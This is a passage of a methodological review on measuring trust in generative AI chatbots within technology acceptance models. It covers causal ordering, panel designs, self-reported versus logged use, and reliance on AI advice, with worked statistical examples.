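The missing study could use existing scales, such as the competence and affective trust items from *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, an epistemic trust scale and the UTAUT questions. Every item should name the same chatbot and task. Participants would then answer questions about four separate outcomes: using the chatbot for that task, giving it a specified piece of personal information, discussing a personal worry with it, and accepting particular factual answers, some of them wrong.

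The analysis would run as follows for each outcome:

1. Fit usefulness, ease of use and social influence, and record the explained variance.
2. Add functional trust, then relational trust, then epistemic trust, and record the coefficients and the rise at each step.
3. Start again with the three kinds of trust and add usefulness, ease of use and social influence afterwards.
4. Remove each construct from the full model in turn, which shows its unique contribution whatever the order of entry.
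5. Test whether a construct's coefficient differs between outcomes. A significant path for disclosure and a non-significant one for use do not by themselves show a difference.

The sample would have to be larger than most in this literature. If the full model explains 65% of the variance, a study needs about 275 people (7.85 × .35 ÷ .01) for an 80% chance of detecting a construct that adds one percentage point. It needs about 550 to detect one that adds half a point, which is roughly what credibility added to Niu and Mazhar's full model.

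A large sample alone would not separate the three kinds of trust. In the survey behind the four-factor trust scale, 6% of respondents thought AI competent but felt no attachment to it. At that rate, a sample of 550 would include only about 33 such people. The researchers would do better to recruit them deliberately, along with users of companion apps who value a chatbot's company more than the information it gives.

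## Which comes first, trust or usefulness

People may find a chatbot useful because they trust it, since an answer they have to check saves them little time. They may also come to trust it because it keeps being useful. A one-time survey can't show which of these happens. Surveys repeated with the same people give hints that trust and usefulness each influence the other. Experiments show what changes trust, but not yet whether it comes before or after usefulness.

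### Two models that fit one set of correlations

Researchers disagree about whether trust affects perceived usefulness or the reverse. Pitts and Motamedi modelled trust as a cause of usefulness, while Samaniego Cho and colleagues, in their synthesis of 40 studies, modelled usefulness as a cause of trust. Arias-Valle, Coria-Augusto and Larrea Arnau also treated usefulness as a cause of trust, along with ease of use and optimism about technology, in their survey of 316 Argentine students.

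The pooled ChatGPT studies by Santini and colleagues show why the data fit either choice. Credibility, their nearest measure of trust, correlated at .49 with usefulness and .60 with intention. Usefulness correlated at .56 with intention. If both constructs affect intention, the two-predictor formula gives their coefficients:

Credibility to intention = (.60 − .56 × .49) ÷ (1 − .49²) = .43

Usefulness to intention = (.56 − .60 × .49) ÷ (1 − .49²) = .35

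These coefficients are the same whichever construct comes first, because intention has the same two predictors in both models.

| | Trust comes first | Usefulness comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow between the two constructs | Credibility to usefulness, .49 | Usefulness to credibility, .49 |
| Implied correlation, credibility and intention | .60 | .60 |
| Implied correlation, usefulness and intention | .56 | .56 |
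| Indirect effect on intention | Credibility through usefulness, .17 | Usefulness through credibility, .21 |

Each model has three coefficients to match three correlations, so both fit perfectly and would fit any other three correlations just as well. A researcher who started from either model could report significant mediation. Explained variance doesn't distinguish the models either, because credibility and usefulness each explain 24% of the variance in the other.

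In *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, Cintron and Thoemmes (2026) count six equivalent mediation models for any three variables, one for each order in which the variables could influence one another. The count rises to 25 if some of the links may come from an unmeasured common cause, such as a general liking for AI. In their example, reversing one arrow raises the indirect effect from .04 to .65 and changes the direct effect from .70 to −.55, with identical fit. They report that reviewers still ask for reversed models in order to choose between them, usually in favor of the one with the significant indirect effect. *That's a Lot to Process!*, a guide to such analyses, makes the same objection to reversing arrows and to comparing fit indices.

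A model of trust, usefulness and intention can be tested against their correlations when it omits a direct path between two of the variables. If usefulness affects intention only through trust, the correlation between usefulness and intention should be .49 × .60, or .29. The observed correlation of .56 rules that model out. But even a correlation of .29 would not have shown whether trust or usefulness comes first, because a model in which trust causes both usefulness and intention also predicts .29.

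### Asking the same people again

A panel survey puts the same questions to the same people on two or more dates. The usual analysis is a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each construct from its own earlier score and the other construct's earlier score:

Trust₂ = a × Trust₁ + b × Usefulness₁ + error

Usefulness₂ = c × Usefulness₁ + d × Trust₁ + error

If b is clearly positive and d is near zero, earlier usefulness predicts later trust but not the reverse. Without the earlier score of the same construct in the model, people who always rate chatbots highly would make every earlier score predict every later one.

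That safeguard is incomplete. Imagine that neither construct influences the other, and that 60% of the variance in each score comes from a stable personal tendency while the rest is random from one date to the next. If the two tendencies correlate at .80, each construct correlates with itself over time at .60 and with the other at .48, whether on the same date or a different one. The model then gives:

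b = d = (.48 − .60 × .48) ÷ (1 − .48²) = .25

A researcher would report that trust and usefulness strengthen each other, even though the example assumes that neither affects the other. The earlier score on one construct is a noisy measure of a person's stable tendency, so the score on the other construct adds information about that tendency.

*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* shows that this problem can distort the size of the paths and even their sign. It proposes giving each person a random intercept, an estimate of their usual level, and analysing departures from it. *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of essay writing with a language model, similarly follows changes within each writer because people interpret rating scales differently. The random-intercept model needs at least three waves of data.

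Psychologists still argue over when to use random intercepts. Lucas defends them in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, and *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* replies that they are neither necessary nor better in every case. Defenders of the older model point out that many theories concern lasting differences between people, as Hamaker (2023) explains in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*. For trust and usefulness, the practical question is usually whether a person who comes to trust a chatbot more will then find it more useful. That is about change within a person, so random intercepts are the better default.

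Ng (2024), in *A longitudinal model of continued acceptance of conversational artificial intelligence*, surveyed a representative sample twice and measured trust, usefulness, ease of use and four other constructs both times. Ease of use and social motivation increased later trust, and trust increased later use. Ng does not report that usefulness influenced trust. The student survey modeled the opposite direction for ease of use, with trust influencing it. With only two waves, though, Ng could not separate stable tendencies from change.

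Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, analysed three waves of responses from American employees. They distinguished cognitive trust, affective trust and calculative trust, which rests on weighing gains against risks. Calculative trust predicted cognitive trust, which predicted affective trust, and each link also ran in reverse. Calculative trust is the closest of the three to usefulness, so the findings suggest that a sense of benefit and a belief in competence reinforce each other. However, the study used a cross-lagged panel model without random intercepts, so stable differences between employees could produce the same two-way pattern.

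A feedback loop is plausible on other grounds. *Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI* simulates one in which perceived performance reinforces trust, and trust rises early before levelling off. The simulation shows what the theory implies, but surveys are needed to find out whether users behave that way.

### What Dutch students reported eight months apart

*A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* (2024) followed students in the Netherlands during roughly the first year of ChatGPT. Of 355 who had used it for their studies, 222 were still students and gave complete answers eight months later. Their average trust fell from 3.84 to 3.08 on a seven-point scale, and their reported use fell from 3.67 to 3.05.

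Students whose trust fell more also tended to cut their use more (.386), after allowing for changes in how creepy they found ChatGPT and how much control they felt over using it. The model explained about 25% of the variance in the change in use. Subtracting each student's first score from the second removes stable differences between students, which is an advantage over a single survey. But both changes cover the same eight months, so lower trust may have reduced use or lower use may have reduced trust. The study did not measure usefulness.

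The figures are harder to interpret because reported use at the two dates correlated at −.25, meaning that the heavier users at first tended to be the lighter users later. The published test statistic for trust implies a correlation of about −.13 between its two dates. Habits and opinions normally carry over to some degree, and the measures of control and creepiness did, at roughly .3 to .4. A complete mix-up of respondents' records therefore seems unlikely, but it is unclear why use and trust did not carry over. When answers carry over so little, the correlation between changes in two measures is close to the average of their correlations at each date, so the panel adds less than its design would suggest.

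The time between measurements also affects the answer. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) asked programming students about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, after a lecture and again after extended use. After the lecture, about half said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. Reports of falling trust were more common after extended use. Prior use of Copilot made no significant difference. A two-wave study that covered only the first stage would find that experience builds trust, and one that started later might find the opposite.

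### Experiments

When people are randomly assigned to different versions of a chatbot, their opinions cannot have influenced which version they got, so there is no doubt about what came first. The experiments described earlier used this method and showed that trust falls when an assistant hides its sponsorship or gives wrong answers, and rises when a chatbot is warmer.

Experiments that vary a chatbot's accuracy don't settle the order of trust and usefulness. Suppose ratings of both rise with accuracy. Accuracy must then come first, which eliminates four of the six possible orders of the three variables, but trust could still come before or after usefulness. Adding the usual mediation analysis brings back the problem of equivalent models, in which either order can fit the data equally well, because the experiment randomised neither trust nor usefulness.

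Separating them takes a change that reaches one construct without directly touching the other. To test the effect of trust, researchers could give everyone identical answers and vary only what they say about the company's conduct, for example whether it sells users' conversations. If trust differs by .50 between the groups and usefulness by .20, the estimated effect is:

Effect of trust on usefulness = .20 ÷ .50 = .40

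The reverse test could hold accuracy constant and vary whether the answers come in the format the task requires.

The calculation requires that the company's conduct affect usefulness only through trust. Most obvious changes to a chatbot fail that condition. More accurate answers are more useful as well as more trustworthy, an explanation gives the user extra information, and warmth also altered ratings of competence in Shang and colleagues' smaller experiment. The information about the company must also shift trust substantially, because dividing by a difference near zero gives a meaningless answer. A one-line disclaimer may not be enough. The experiment would also test trust in the company's integrity, which may not affect usefulness in the same way as trust in the answers.

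### What predicts trust

Predicting trust means putting it on the left of the equation, and several recent surveys do so.

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate ChatGPT on seven qualities, which together explained 44% of the variance in their overall trust. Perceived expertise had the largest coefficient (.34), followed by a scale labelled risk (.19), on which higher scores meant better ethical compliance. The study describes ease of use and transparency as secondary influences, but neither is statistically significant. Human-likeness had a coefficient of −.01, and one interviewee said, "Any attempt that it makes to be human-like makes me distrust it".

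By contrast, *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of 2,187 people in China, found that warmth and competence were the most important of 19 factors. Warmth differs from human-likeness, since a chatbot can be considerate without posing as a person. The Edinburgh survey therefore counts against using human-likeness to measure relational trust, but it gives no reason to drop relational trust from a model.

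Bilal, Öörni and Mezei (2026), in *Understanding Trust in GenAI*, surveyed 262 students and young adults, mainly in Sweden, Finland and the United Kingdom. All of them read the same academic prompts and the same AI response with a short explanation, then rated its reliability, its explanation and their trust. The published paths to trust are .442 for reliability and .286 for explanation quality. These are unstandardized and come from separate models, and converting them gives the plain correlations of .51 and .36. With both predictors in one equation, the correlation table gives:

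Reliability to trust = (.510 − .364 × .511) ÷ (1 − .511²) = .44

Explanation quality to trust = (.364 − .510 × .511) ÷ (1 − .511²) = .14

Together they explain 27% of the variance in trust, and reliability alone explains 26%. Reliability's share is partly due to wording, because the trust scale includes "I believe that GenAI provides reliable output", which nearly repeats the reliability question.

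Bilal and colleagues say that the common scenario gives their survey a quasi-experimental element. It ensured that everyone judged the same thing, but an experiment compares responses to different versions, and this survey had only one. All the variation in perceived reliability came from the readers, so the .44 describes how their judgements are related and can't show how much trust a more reliable chatbot would gain.

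The survey's mediation result also depends heavily on the assumed direction. Bilal and colleagues treat trust as the link between reliability and intention, and on their correlations trust mediates about 12% of the association between them. The data also fit a model in which trust comes first and influences perceived reliability, in which case reliability would mediate about two-thirds of the association between trust and intention.

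Attitudes explain about as much of the variance in trust as these judgements of quality do. The predictors in *Trust and truth in the post-truth era* explained 39% of the variance, but the study labels its outcome "trust in reality", so it is unclear what the students were rating. *The Impact of Performance Expectancy, Workload, Risk, and Satisfaction on Trust*, a survey of 607 American ChatGPT users, includes usefulness in its model. That model explained 65% of the variance in trust, according to a summary titled *Investigating Factors Behind User Trust in ChatGPT*.

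| Sample | Predictors of trust, with coefficients where published or recalculated | Variance explained in trust |
|---|---|---|
| 607 American ChatGPT users | Usefulness, workload, satisfaction, risk against benefit | 65% |
| 115 Edinburgh students | Expertise .34, ethical compliance .19, transparency .15, ease of use .12, predictability .03, human-likeness −.01, reputation −.01 | 44% |
| 207 university students | Negative attitude −.45, critical inquiry −.35, positive attitude .31 | 39% |
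| 262 students and young adults | Reliability .44, explanation quality .14 | 27% |

The ranking makes acceptance constructs look like the best predictors, but the 65% also includes satisfaction and the balance of risk and benefit. Overlapping questions may also account for part of it, as they did for the link between trust and usefulness in the student survey. Zhang and colleagues' pooled correlations give a fairer comparison, and they show trust correlating almost equally with usefulness and product performance. In the Edinburgh survey, ease of use was less closely related to trust than perceived expertise was. Usefulness therefore predicts trust about as well as perceived accuracy does, and ease of use predicts it less well, so the evidence doesn't show that acceptance constructs are the better predictors.

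The role of experience is harder to determine because surveys measure it in different ways. Edinburgh students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, against 2.85 for the others. Those who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than the rest (3.06 against 3.35). Among Bilal and colleagues' respondents, greater experience with AI was associated with lower trust (−.21). Frequent use may build trust, but people also use a tool more often because they trust it, as noted in the Edinburgh study.

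Neither survey included noticed errors as a predictor of trust, so their effect cannot be compared with that of usefulness. The Edinburgh interviews suggest that errors do affect trust. One postgraduate began to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that they did not exist. An undergraduate came to trust it more after checking its answers and finding them mostly right, and was comfortable using it for debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug".

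A survey question about errors would miss those that users never catch. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that users had limited awareness that language models invent information, and that some participants who said they checked everything had accepted AI summaries uncritically. People who report no errors may have a reliable chatbot, or they may not be checking. Researchers could tell these cases apart by planting a known number of errors in the answers and recording how many each person finds before asking about trust.

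## Checking the answers against behaviour

Trust scores predict people's responses to other survey questions much better than they predict what people do with a chatbot's answers. In one of the few direct tests, trust in a piece of AI health advice explained about 12% of the variance in whether people switched to it. Most acceptance studies measure intention but not behaviour, although a university or hospital usually wants to know whether people act on the answers.

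A student who thinks a chatbot is useful may plan to use it and then forget. Their report of how often they use it may differ from the company's logs. Even a student who opens it every day may reject most of what it writes instead of handing it in.

### From intention to recorded use

Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010), in *Does the Technology Acceptance Model Predict Actual Use?*, reviewed 79 studies that had compared TAM's constructs with reported or recorded use. Intention was likely to correlate with use, but usefulness and ease of use were less likely to. The reviewers counted how many studies found each relationship but did not measure its strength. In the comparison by Sharma and colleagues, usefulness had an average correlation of only .16 with use in system records.

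Generative AI research has not closed this gap, since the pooled coefficient of .52 from intention to use relies on people's own reports. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) examined the accuracy of such reports by pooling 66 comparisons of self-reported and logged media use from 44 studies. The average correlation was .38 (confidence interval .33 to .42), so self-reports accounted for about 14% of the variance in logged use. Nearly all the comparisons concerned phones or social media, and none concerned chatbots.

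Parry and colleagues also compared average reported use with average logged use in 49 cases. Only three reported averages came within 5% of the logged one. Of the rest, 23 were too high and 23 too low, so researchers cannot correct the error by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Asking for a number instead of a rating did not make reports significantly more accurate, although only six comparisons used rating scales. Asking for hours per week, as Sharma and colleagues advise, therefore reduces the overlap between survey questions but does not guarantee accurate answers.

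People find it hard to recall behaviour that is frequent and mixed in with other activities, such as short chatbot exchanges during a working day. Logs have gaps too, because one person may use a work account, a private account and an assistant built into a word processor.

| Step | Available estimate | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to intention | .56 | The two scales repeat each other's wording |
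| Intention to reported use | .52 | Plans change, and one person reports both |
| Reported use to recorded use | .38 | People misremember |
| Recorded use to reliance | No pooled estimate | People check or reject the answers |

Multiplying the three estimates gives a rough idea of how well usefulness predicts recorded use:

.56 × .52 × .38 = .11

The calculation assumes that each step affects only the next one. It also uses the .38 from other media and treats the .52, a direct effect, as a correlation. Even so, the result is close to the .16 that Sharma and colleagues found.

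### What chatbot logs add

Chatbot companies can easily compare what users say with what they do because they hold records of both. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked users' answers to an 11-question pop-up survey with their conversations, because self-reports may reflect how people see themselves more than how they behave. The questions were mainly about whether ChatGPT seemed more like a tool or a companion. An acceptance study could use the same design with items on usefulness and trust.

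Outside researchers have to ask people to donate their chat histories. For *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) collected 140,834 messages from 52 Americans who used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. Before uploading anything, participants ranked the roles in which they used the chatbot. The eight roles formed four pairs. In one role of each pair, the user hands a judgement over to the chatbot ("What should my fitness goals be?"), and in the other, the user asks for help in reaching one ("What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?"). A language model then sorted the messages into the same roles.

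Only 12 of the 52 participants (23%) correctly named their most frequent role, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among eight. Asking the chatbot to decide ranked third in participants' reports but first in the logs. Asking for relevant considerations without a verdict ranked second in the reports but second to last in the logs. When a role that hands over judgement was among someone's three most frequent, the person left it out or ranked it near the bottom 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles.

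Some of this mismatch may come from how the language model sorted the messages into roles, as it agreed with human annotators on about 73% of the messages they checked. Participants may also have understood the roles differently. After seeing the analysis, 51 of the 52 participants accepted it as accurate, but this is weaker support than it seems because believing an AI's account of one's behaviour over one's own memory is itself a form of reliance.

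The errors matter for trust research because they run mostly in one direction. People under-reported the requests that come closest to reliance, so a questionnaire about chatbot use would miss much of the behaviour that trust should predict.

This comparison covers only kinds of use. The nearest recent evidence on amounts of use comes from TikTok. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), about 60% of users reported a range of viewing time that matched their logs within a 25% margin. Almost all the others overestimated. For frequency, 74% were about right and two-thirds of the rest guessed too low. If chatbot users make the same mistakes, they will tend to overestimate how long they use chatbots and underestimate how often. The correlations between reports and logs were still only low to moderate, because a rough match within a wide range does little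 to rank one user against another.

People who donate logs may also differ from those who refuse. Of the 932 people who started Cheng and colleagues' survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 Character.AI users who donated their chats were more often single, had used the chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than the other participants. The researchers adjusted for this with a selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and uses that estimate to correct the results.

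People who donate their data do not always differ from those who decline. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers asked 767 established ChatGPT users for their records from the survey platform Prolific. The 425 who supplied them used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who did not. But the researchers had already selected all 767 at an earlier stage, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who refuse at the outset.

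People need to trust the researchers and be comfortable with what their chat history contains before they will hand it over. A trust study that relies on donated logs could therefore lose many of its most distrustful participants. Researchers can check for this by asking everyone the trust questions before requesting logs, then comparing the scores of donors and non-donors.

### How researchers measure reliance

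Logs show what people asked, but often not whether they followed the answer. To measure reliance, researchers usually record a person's own answer, show the advice and then ask again. When the answer is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone guesses that a meal contains 400 calories, a chatbot says 600, and the person settles on 550:

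(550 − 400) ÷ (600 − 400) = .75

The score measures how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice. Ignoring the advice scores 0, moving three-quarters of the way scores .75, and adopting it scores 1. The score is unreliable when the first answer is already close to the advice. If the advice is 600, someone who moves from 590 to 610 scores 2 for a trivial change, and someone who starts at exactly 600 gets no score because the formula divides by zero. Averages are also ambiguous, since a mean of .50 could come from everyone moving halfway or from half the people adopting the advice completely and the other half ignoring it.

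When people choose between options, researchers count how many switch to the advised option. They have to leave out anyone who had already chosen it, since those people had nothing to change.

Neither measure shows whether relying on the advice was sensible. Suppose three people each disagree with a chatbot in 100 cases, and the chatbot is right in 80 of each person's cases.

| Person | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Follows overall |
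|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Checks the answers | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 76% |
| Accepts about three in four at random | 61 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 76% |

The person who checks and the person who accepts at random have the same overall reliance, although the second adopts nearly four times as many errors. A trust scale that predicts overall reliance perfectly could not tell them apart. To distinguish them, researchers need to include some advice they know is wrong. Cheng and colleagues point out that questions such as whether to leave a job have no correct answer to compare against, so a study can measure only how far people defer.

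Reliance has causes other than trust. A person who is unsure of their first answer will move further towards any advice, so it helps to record their confidence before they see the advice.

### Trust scores against reliance

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) tested a trust scale against whether people changed their choice of care after reading AI advice. Each of 385 British adults read one of 27 descriptions of symptoms, based on real cases, and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They read advice from OpenAI's o3 model and chose again. They then rated five trust items, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and five distrust items.

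The AI's advice matched the first choice of 239 participants, so the researchers measured reliance only among the other 146. If they had counted every final choice that matched the advice, 62% of the sample could have looked reliant just by keeping their first choice.

| Measure | Correlation with switching | 95% interval | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust items | .35 | .20 to .49 | 12% |
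| Trust in Automation Scale | .24 | .09 to .39 | 6% |
| TAIGHA distrust items | −.19 | −.34 to −.02 | 4% |
| General tendency to trust technology | .07 | −.10 to .23 | under 1% |

Kopka and colleagues conclude that a scale written for a particular kind of advice explains behaviour better than a general one. The evidence is clear for the comparison with the general tendency to trust technology, but weaker for the Trust in Automation Scale. That scale and the advice-specific one correlate at .67, and a standard test of the difference between their correlations with behaviour (.35 and .24) gives a p value of about .09.

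The .35 may also be too high as an estimate of how well trust predicts reliance. Participants rated their trust after making their second choice, so those who had just switched had a reason to rate the advice favourably. Several items are also about following or relying on the advice, which is close to the outcome. However, the yes-or-no outcome lowers the estimate, because it limits the correlation to about .80 when the sample splits evenly. In a 2025 preprint of the study, Kopka and colleagues acknowledged that the scale had limited power to predict behaviour, partly because people also draw on what they already know.

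The results give little support to scoring distrust separately when the aim is to predict reliance. Trust and distrust correlated at −.79 in the full sample. With both as predictors of switching, the two-predictor formula gives:

Trust = (.35 − .19 × .79) ÷ (1 − .79²) = .53

Distrust = (−.19 + .35 × .79) ÷ (1 − .79²) = .23

Separating distrust from trust fitted the questionnaire answers better than a single factor did, but distrust did not clearly help to predict what people chose. Adding it raises the explained variance by only two points, and its coefficient is not statistically significant. The coefficient's positive sign would mean that, among people with equal trust, the more distrustful switched more.

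In *Trust in AI*, Üstün, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) developed a 21-item scale for distance learners in Turkey and reported that trust was not significantly associated with "system engagement frequency" (−.055, p = .554). They measured this frequency by counting how many times each of 118 students had logged in to the university's learning platform. A student can log in daily for course materials without ever opening a chatbot, so the result is almost no evidence about whether trust is related to AI use.

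If the researchers had measured AI use, this scale would probably have correlated with it partly because of the scale's content. Seven of its 21 items concern benefit and usability, and one item, "I use AI tools to personalize my learning process", is a report of use.

General scales may predict reliance poorly because people do not apply their general opinion of AI to each answer. Urban, Beranová and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,289 university students about generative AI in general and about specific tasks. A cluster analysis, which groups people with similar answers, produced three profiles:

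- 40% trusted AI highly and checked little.
- 38% were sceptical in general but trusted specific outputs.
- 22% had low trust and felt a strong need to check.

A general trust question would group the last two groups together as sceptics, 60% of the students. Nearly two-thirds of those sceptics still trusted particular answers. The students with high trust relied on ChatGPT the most. Cluster analysis can split gradual differences into sharply separate groups, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the inconsistent group.

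Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence on relational trust from recorded behaviour. In their experiment, 520 people discussed a personal decision with a language model that the researchers described as either an AI or a human. Before the conversation, those in the AI group described AI with a metaphor, and a language model rated how warm each metaphor was. People whose metaphors were one standard deviation warmer had 55% higher odds of asking the AI for a judgement or decision at least once. About 65% of the group did so, and a 55% increase in the odds would raise a person's probability of asking from 65% to about 75%.

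Because the metaphors came before the conversation, the requests could not have influenced them. But people who describe AI warmly may generally like it more, and the analysis did not control for usefulness or functional trust. People may also ask for a decision without acting on it.

### Why people use what they do not trust

Public surveys show how far use and stated trust can differ. *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI* (Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of 514 Danish adults agreed that they could trust generative AI, while 36% disagreed. Although 43% found the technology welcoming, only 14% called it reliable and 9% thought it put users' well-being first. A relational scale based on friendliness would therefore show much higher trust than one based on benevolence. The survey dates from 2024, so opinions of current products may differ.

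The contrast is sharper among software developers. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow in which just over half of developers used AI tools daily but only a third trusted their accuracy. If both figures describe the same people, at least one developer in six used AI every day without trusting it to be accurate. Use also grew in the logs of Cheng and colleagues' 52 donors, who roughly doubled their number of messages each year, and 23 of them said they used AI more than they would like.

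Convenience explains much of this. Suppose that writing a piece of code takes a developer 20 minutes, and that getting a version from an AI and testing it takes five. If the AI fails 60% of the time and the developer then has to write the code anyway, the expected time is:

5 + .60 × 20 = 17 minutes

The developer saves time even though the tool is wrong more often than right, because the break-even success rate is only 25% (5 minutes of testing ÷ 20 minutes saved by a correct answer). If testing took 15 minutes, the tool would have to be right 75% of the time. Trust should therefore predict use best where answers are hard to check, as with medical or legal advice, and worst where a quick test exposes errors. An acceptance study could test this by asking how long people take to check an answer.

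Workplace requirements also weaken the link, because distrustful employees still use an AI tool when their employer expects everyone to. A participant in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted to use AI less but called using it "kind of unavoidable" at work. UTAUT allows for compulsory use through its voluntariness moderator.

Lack of alternatives has a similar effect. Someone with a worrying symptom at night may have only a chatbot to ask. Kopka and colleagues note that people may follow health advice from an AI tool they don't consider trustworthy. Such a person cares whether the chatbot is better than guessing, so asking how much people trust it compared with the available alternatives might predict use better than asking about trust alone.

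These conditions do not refute a path from trust to intention, because a path coefficient compares people with one another. It would stay the same if everyone's trust fell by one point. Most developers may doubt AI's accuracy, yet those who doubt it least may still use it most. It is a mistake to treat acceptance as evidence of trust, or to expect use to fall because trust is low.

Mixing voluntary and compulsory users can also hide a real relationship. Suppose that trust and use correlate at .40 among people who choose freely and at zero among an equal number whose employer requires AI. The compulsory users score one standard deviation higher on use and half a standard deviation lower on trust. The correlation in the combined sample is:

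(.20 − .125) ÷ √(1.25 × 1.0625) = .07

The .20 is the average relationship within the two groups, and the .125 arises because the group with more use has less trust. The denominator accounts for the extra spread from the difference between the groups. A researcher who saw only the .07 would conclude that trust hardly matters, although it matters considerably for people who have a choice. A survey can find out whether use is compulsory with one question.

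### Whether intention explains continued use

Most acceptance studies examine why people start using a tool. Calefato and colleagues studied why developers in small and medium-sized Italian firms keep using generative AI. They followed 17 developers at one company for six months with surveys, interviews and observation, then surveyed 154 developers across several firms. Their version of UTAUT2 explained 64.7% of the variance in the intention to continue. Usefulness was the strongest predictor, followed by enjoyment and then ease of use. Social influence and facilitating conditions had no significant effect, which fits UTAUT because these developers were free to choose their tools.

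The outcome is still an intention. Calefato and colleagues use it as a proxy for continued use, citing earlier research in which stated intentions strongly predicted whether people carried on. The 2022 meta-analysis by Blut and colleagues suggests more caution, with an average correlation of .50 between intention and use, which many of the studies measured by self-report. If the predictors affect use only through intention, the variance in use that they explain is:

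.647 × .50² = .16

A model that explains about two-thirds of the variance in developers' plans might explain about a sixth of the variance in what they do.

Calefato and colleagues also dropped habit from the model, on theoretical grounds and because of what they saw in the pilot. In Blut and colleagues' data, habit predicted use better than intention did. Habit should matter most among experienced users, because a developer who accepts an assistant's suggestions automatically is acting with little conscious intention.

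Trust is missing as well, although the paper opens with the gap between developers' heavy use of AI and their doubts about its accuracy. Usefulness and enjoyment could keep sceptical developers using these tools, but we cannot test that idea with this model. Perceived usefulness may also differ from the time actually saved. Calefato and colleagues describe an experiment in which GitHub Copilot did not shorten task completion time, yet most participants preferred to keep it for daily programming.

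A stronger study would be fairly easy to run with coding assistants. Employers can see from licence records who still uses the tool after six months. The software can record which suggestions a developer accepts, and the project's version history shows how much of that code survives review. Researchers could measure usefulness, trust, habit and intention at the start, then compare how well each predicts continued use and the share of AI-written code that developers keep unchanged.

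## Keeping, extending or replacing the acceptance model

For most studies of generative AI, the evidence favours keeping TAM or UTAUT and adding the one kind of trust that fits the research question. The best-known replacement reuses most of UTAUT's constructs in a new arrangement. Two studies from 2026 compared TAM with an AI-specific model on the same people and reached opposite conclusions. Delegating work to an AI agent is the hardest case for TAM and UTAUT, because neither has a construct for handing over control.

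### The case for keeping the model

Researchers who favor keeping TAM or UTAUT want to be able to compare technologies. Asking the same few questions about spreadsheets, phones and chatbots lets them see what is unusual about chatbots. *A Systematic Review of User Attitudes Toward GenAI* (2025) found that UTAUT was the most common framework, used in 50 of 243 studies. Its meta-analysis found no sign that the effects of usefulness and ease of use on intention had changed with year of publication (p = .528). This is only weak evidence of stability, because coefficients vary so much between studies that a modest trend would be hard to detect.

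Venkatesh set out a version of this position for AI at work in a 2022 research agenda, *Adoption and Use of AI Tools*. He kept UTAUT as the base and proposed studying the characteristics of the employee, the tool and the workplace around it, along with interventions by the employer. In this approach, a tool's errors or opacity can matter by changing a belief that UTAUT already measures, such as usefulness. Trust could then have a large total effect on intention and almost no direct one, as it did in the student survey by Pitts and Motamedi.

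Anyone who keeps the model still has to choose a version. UTAUT2 explained 74% of the variance in consumers' intention, against 56% for UTAUT in the same data. *A Decision Framework for Selecting Technology Acceptance and Use Models* (Britto, 2026) offers 16 questions for choosing among TAM, its two extensions, UTAUT and UTAUT2. The first questions cover whether people use the technology at work or as consumers, and whether they have a choice. Later ones cover the stage of adoption, the kind of explanation wanted and the level of detail. Britto applied the questions to two research scenarios, and in one of them the measures suited a different model from the one the researchers had named. None of the five models includes trust, so the framework can't help researchers decide whether to add it.

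### The case for extending it

Supporters of extension argue that AI provokes reactions that office software did not. In *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI*, Wolfe, Price and colleagues (2025) bring back three constructs that UTAUT left out in 2003: attitude, anxiety and self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to use a system). They reason that someone may find an AI tool easy to operate and still doubt their ability to supervise it. Fear of losing a job could also put people off a tool they consider useful.

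TAM3 already includes anxiety and self-efficacy, but as causes of ease of use. It therefore implies that anxiety should have little direct effect on intention once ease of use is in the model, whereas Wolfe and colleagues' position implies that a direct effect should remain.

Their study did not test this. They surveyed 2,257 employees of a consulting firm and compared average scores by seniority, experience and region, without estimating any paths to intention. The groups differed little, and the differences between them explained at most about 4% of the variation in any construct.

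Only the 1,256 employees who already used AI answered the UTAUT questions, because the researchers reasoned that non-users had no experience to judge from. But if anxiety keeps people away from AI, it should be highest among the 1,001 non-users. Usefulness and intention correlated at only .30. The intention scale had a reliability of .63, and correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to .42. Surveying only users may also have lowered the correlation by narrowing the range of answers.

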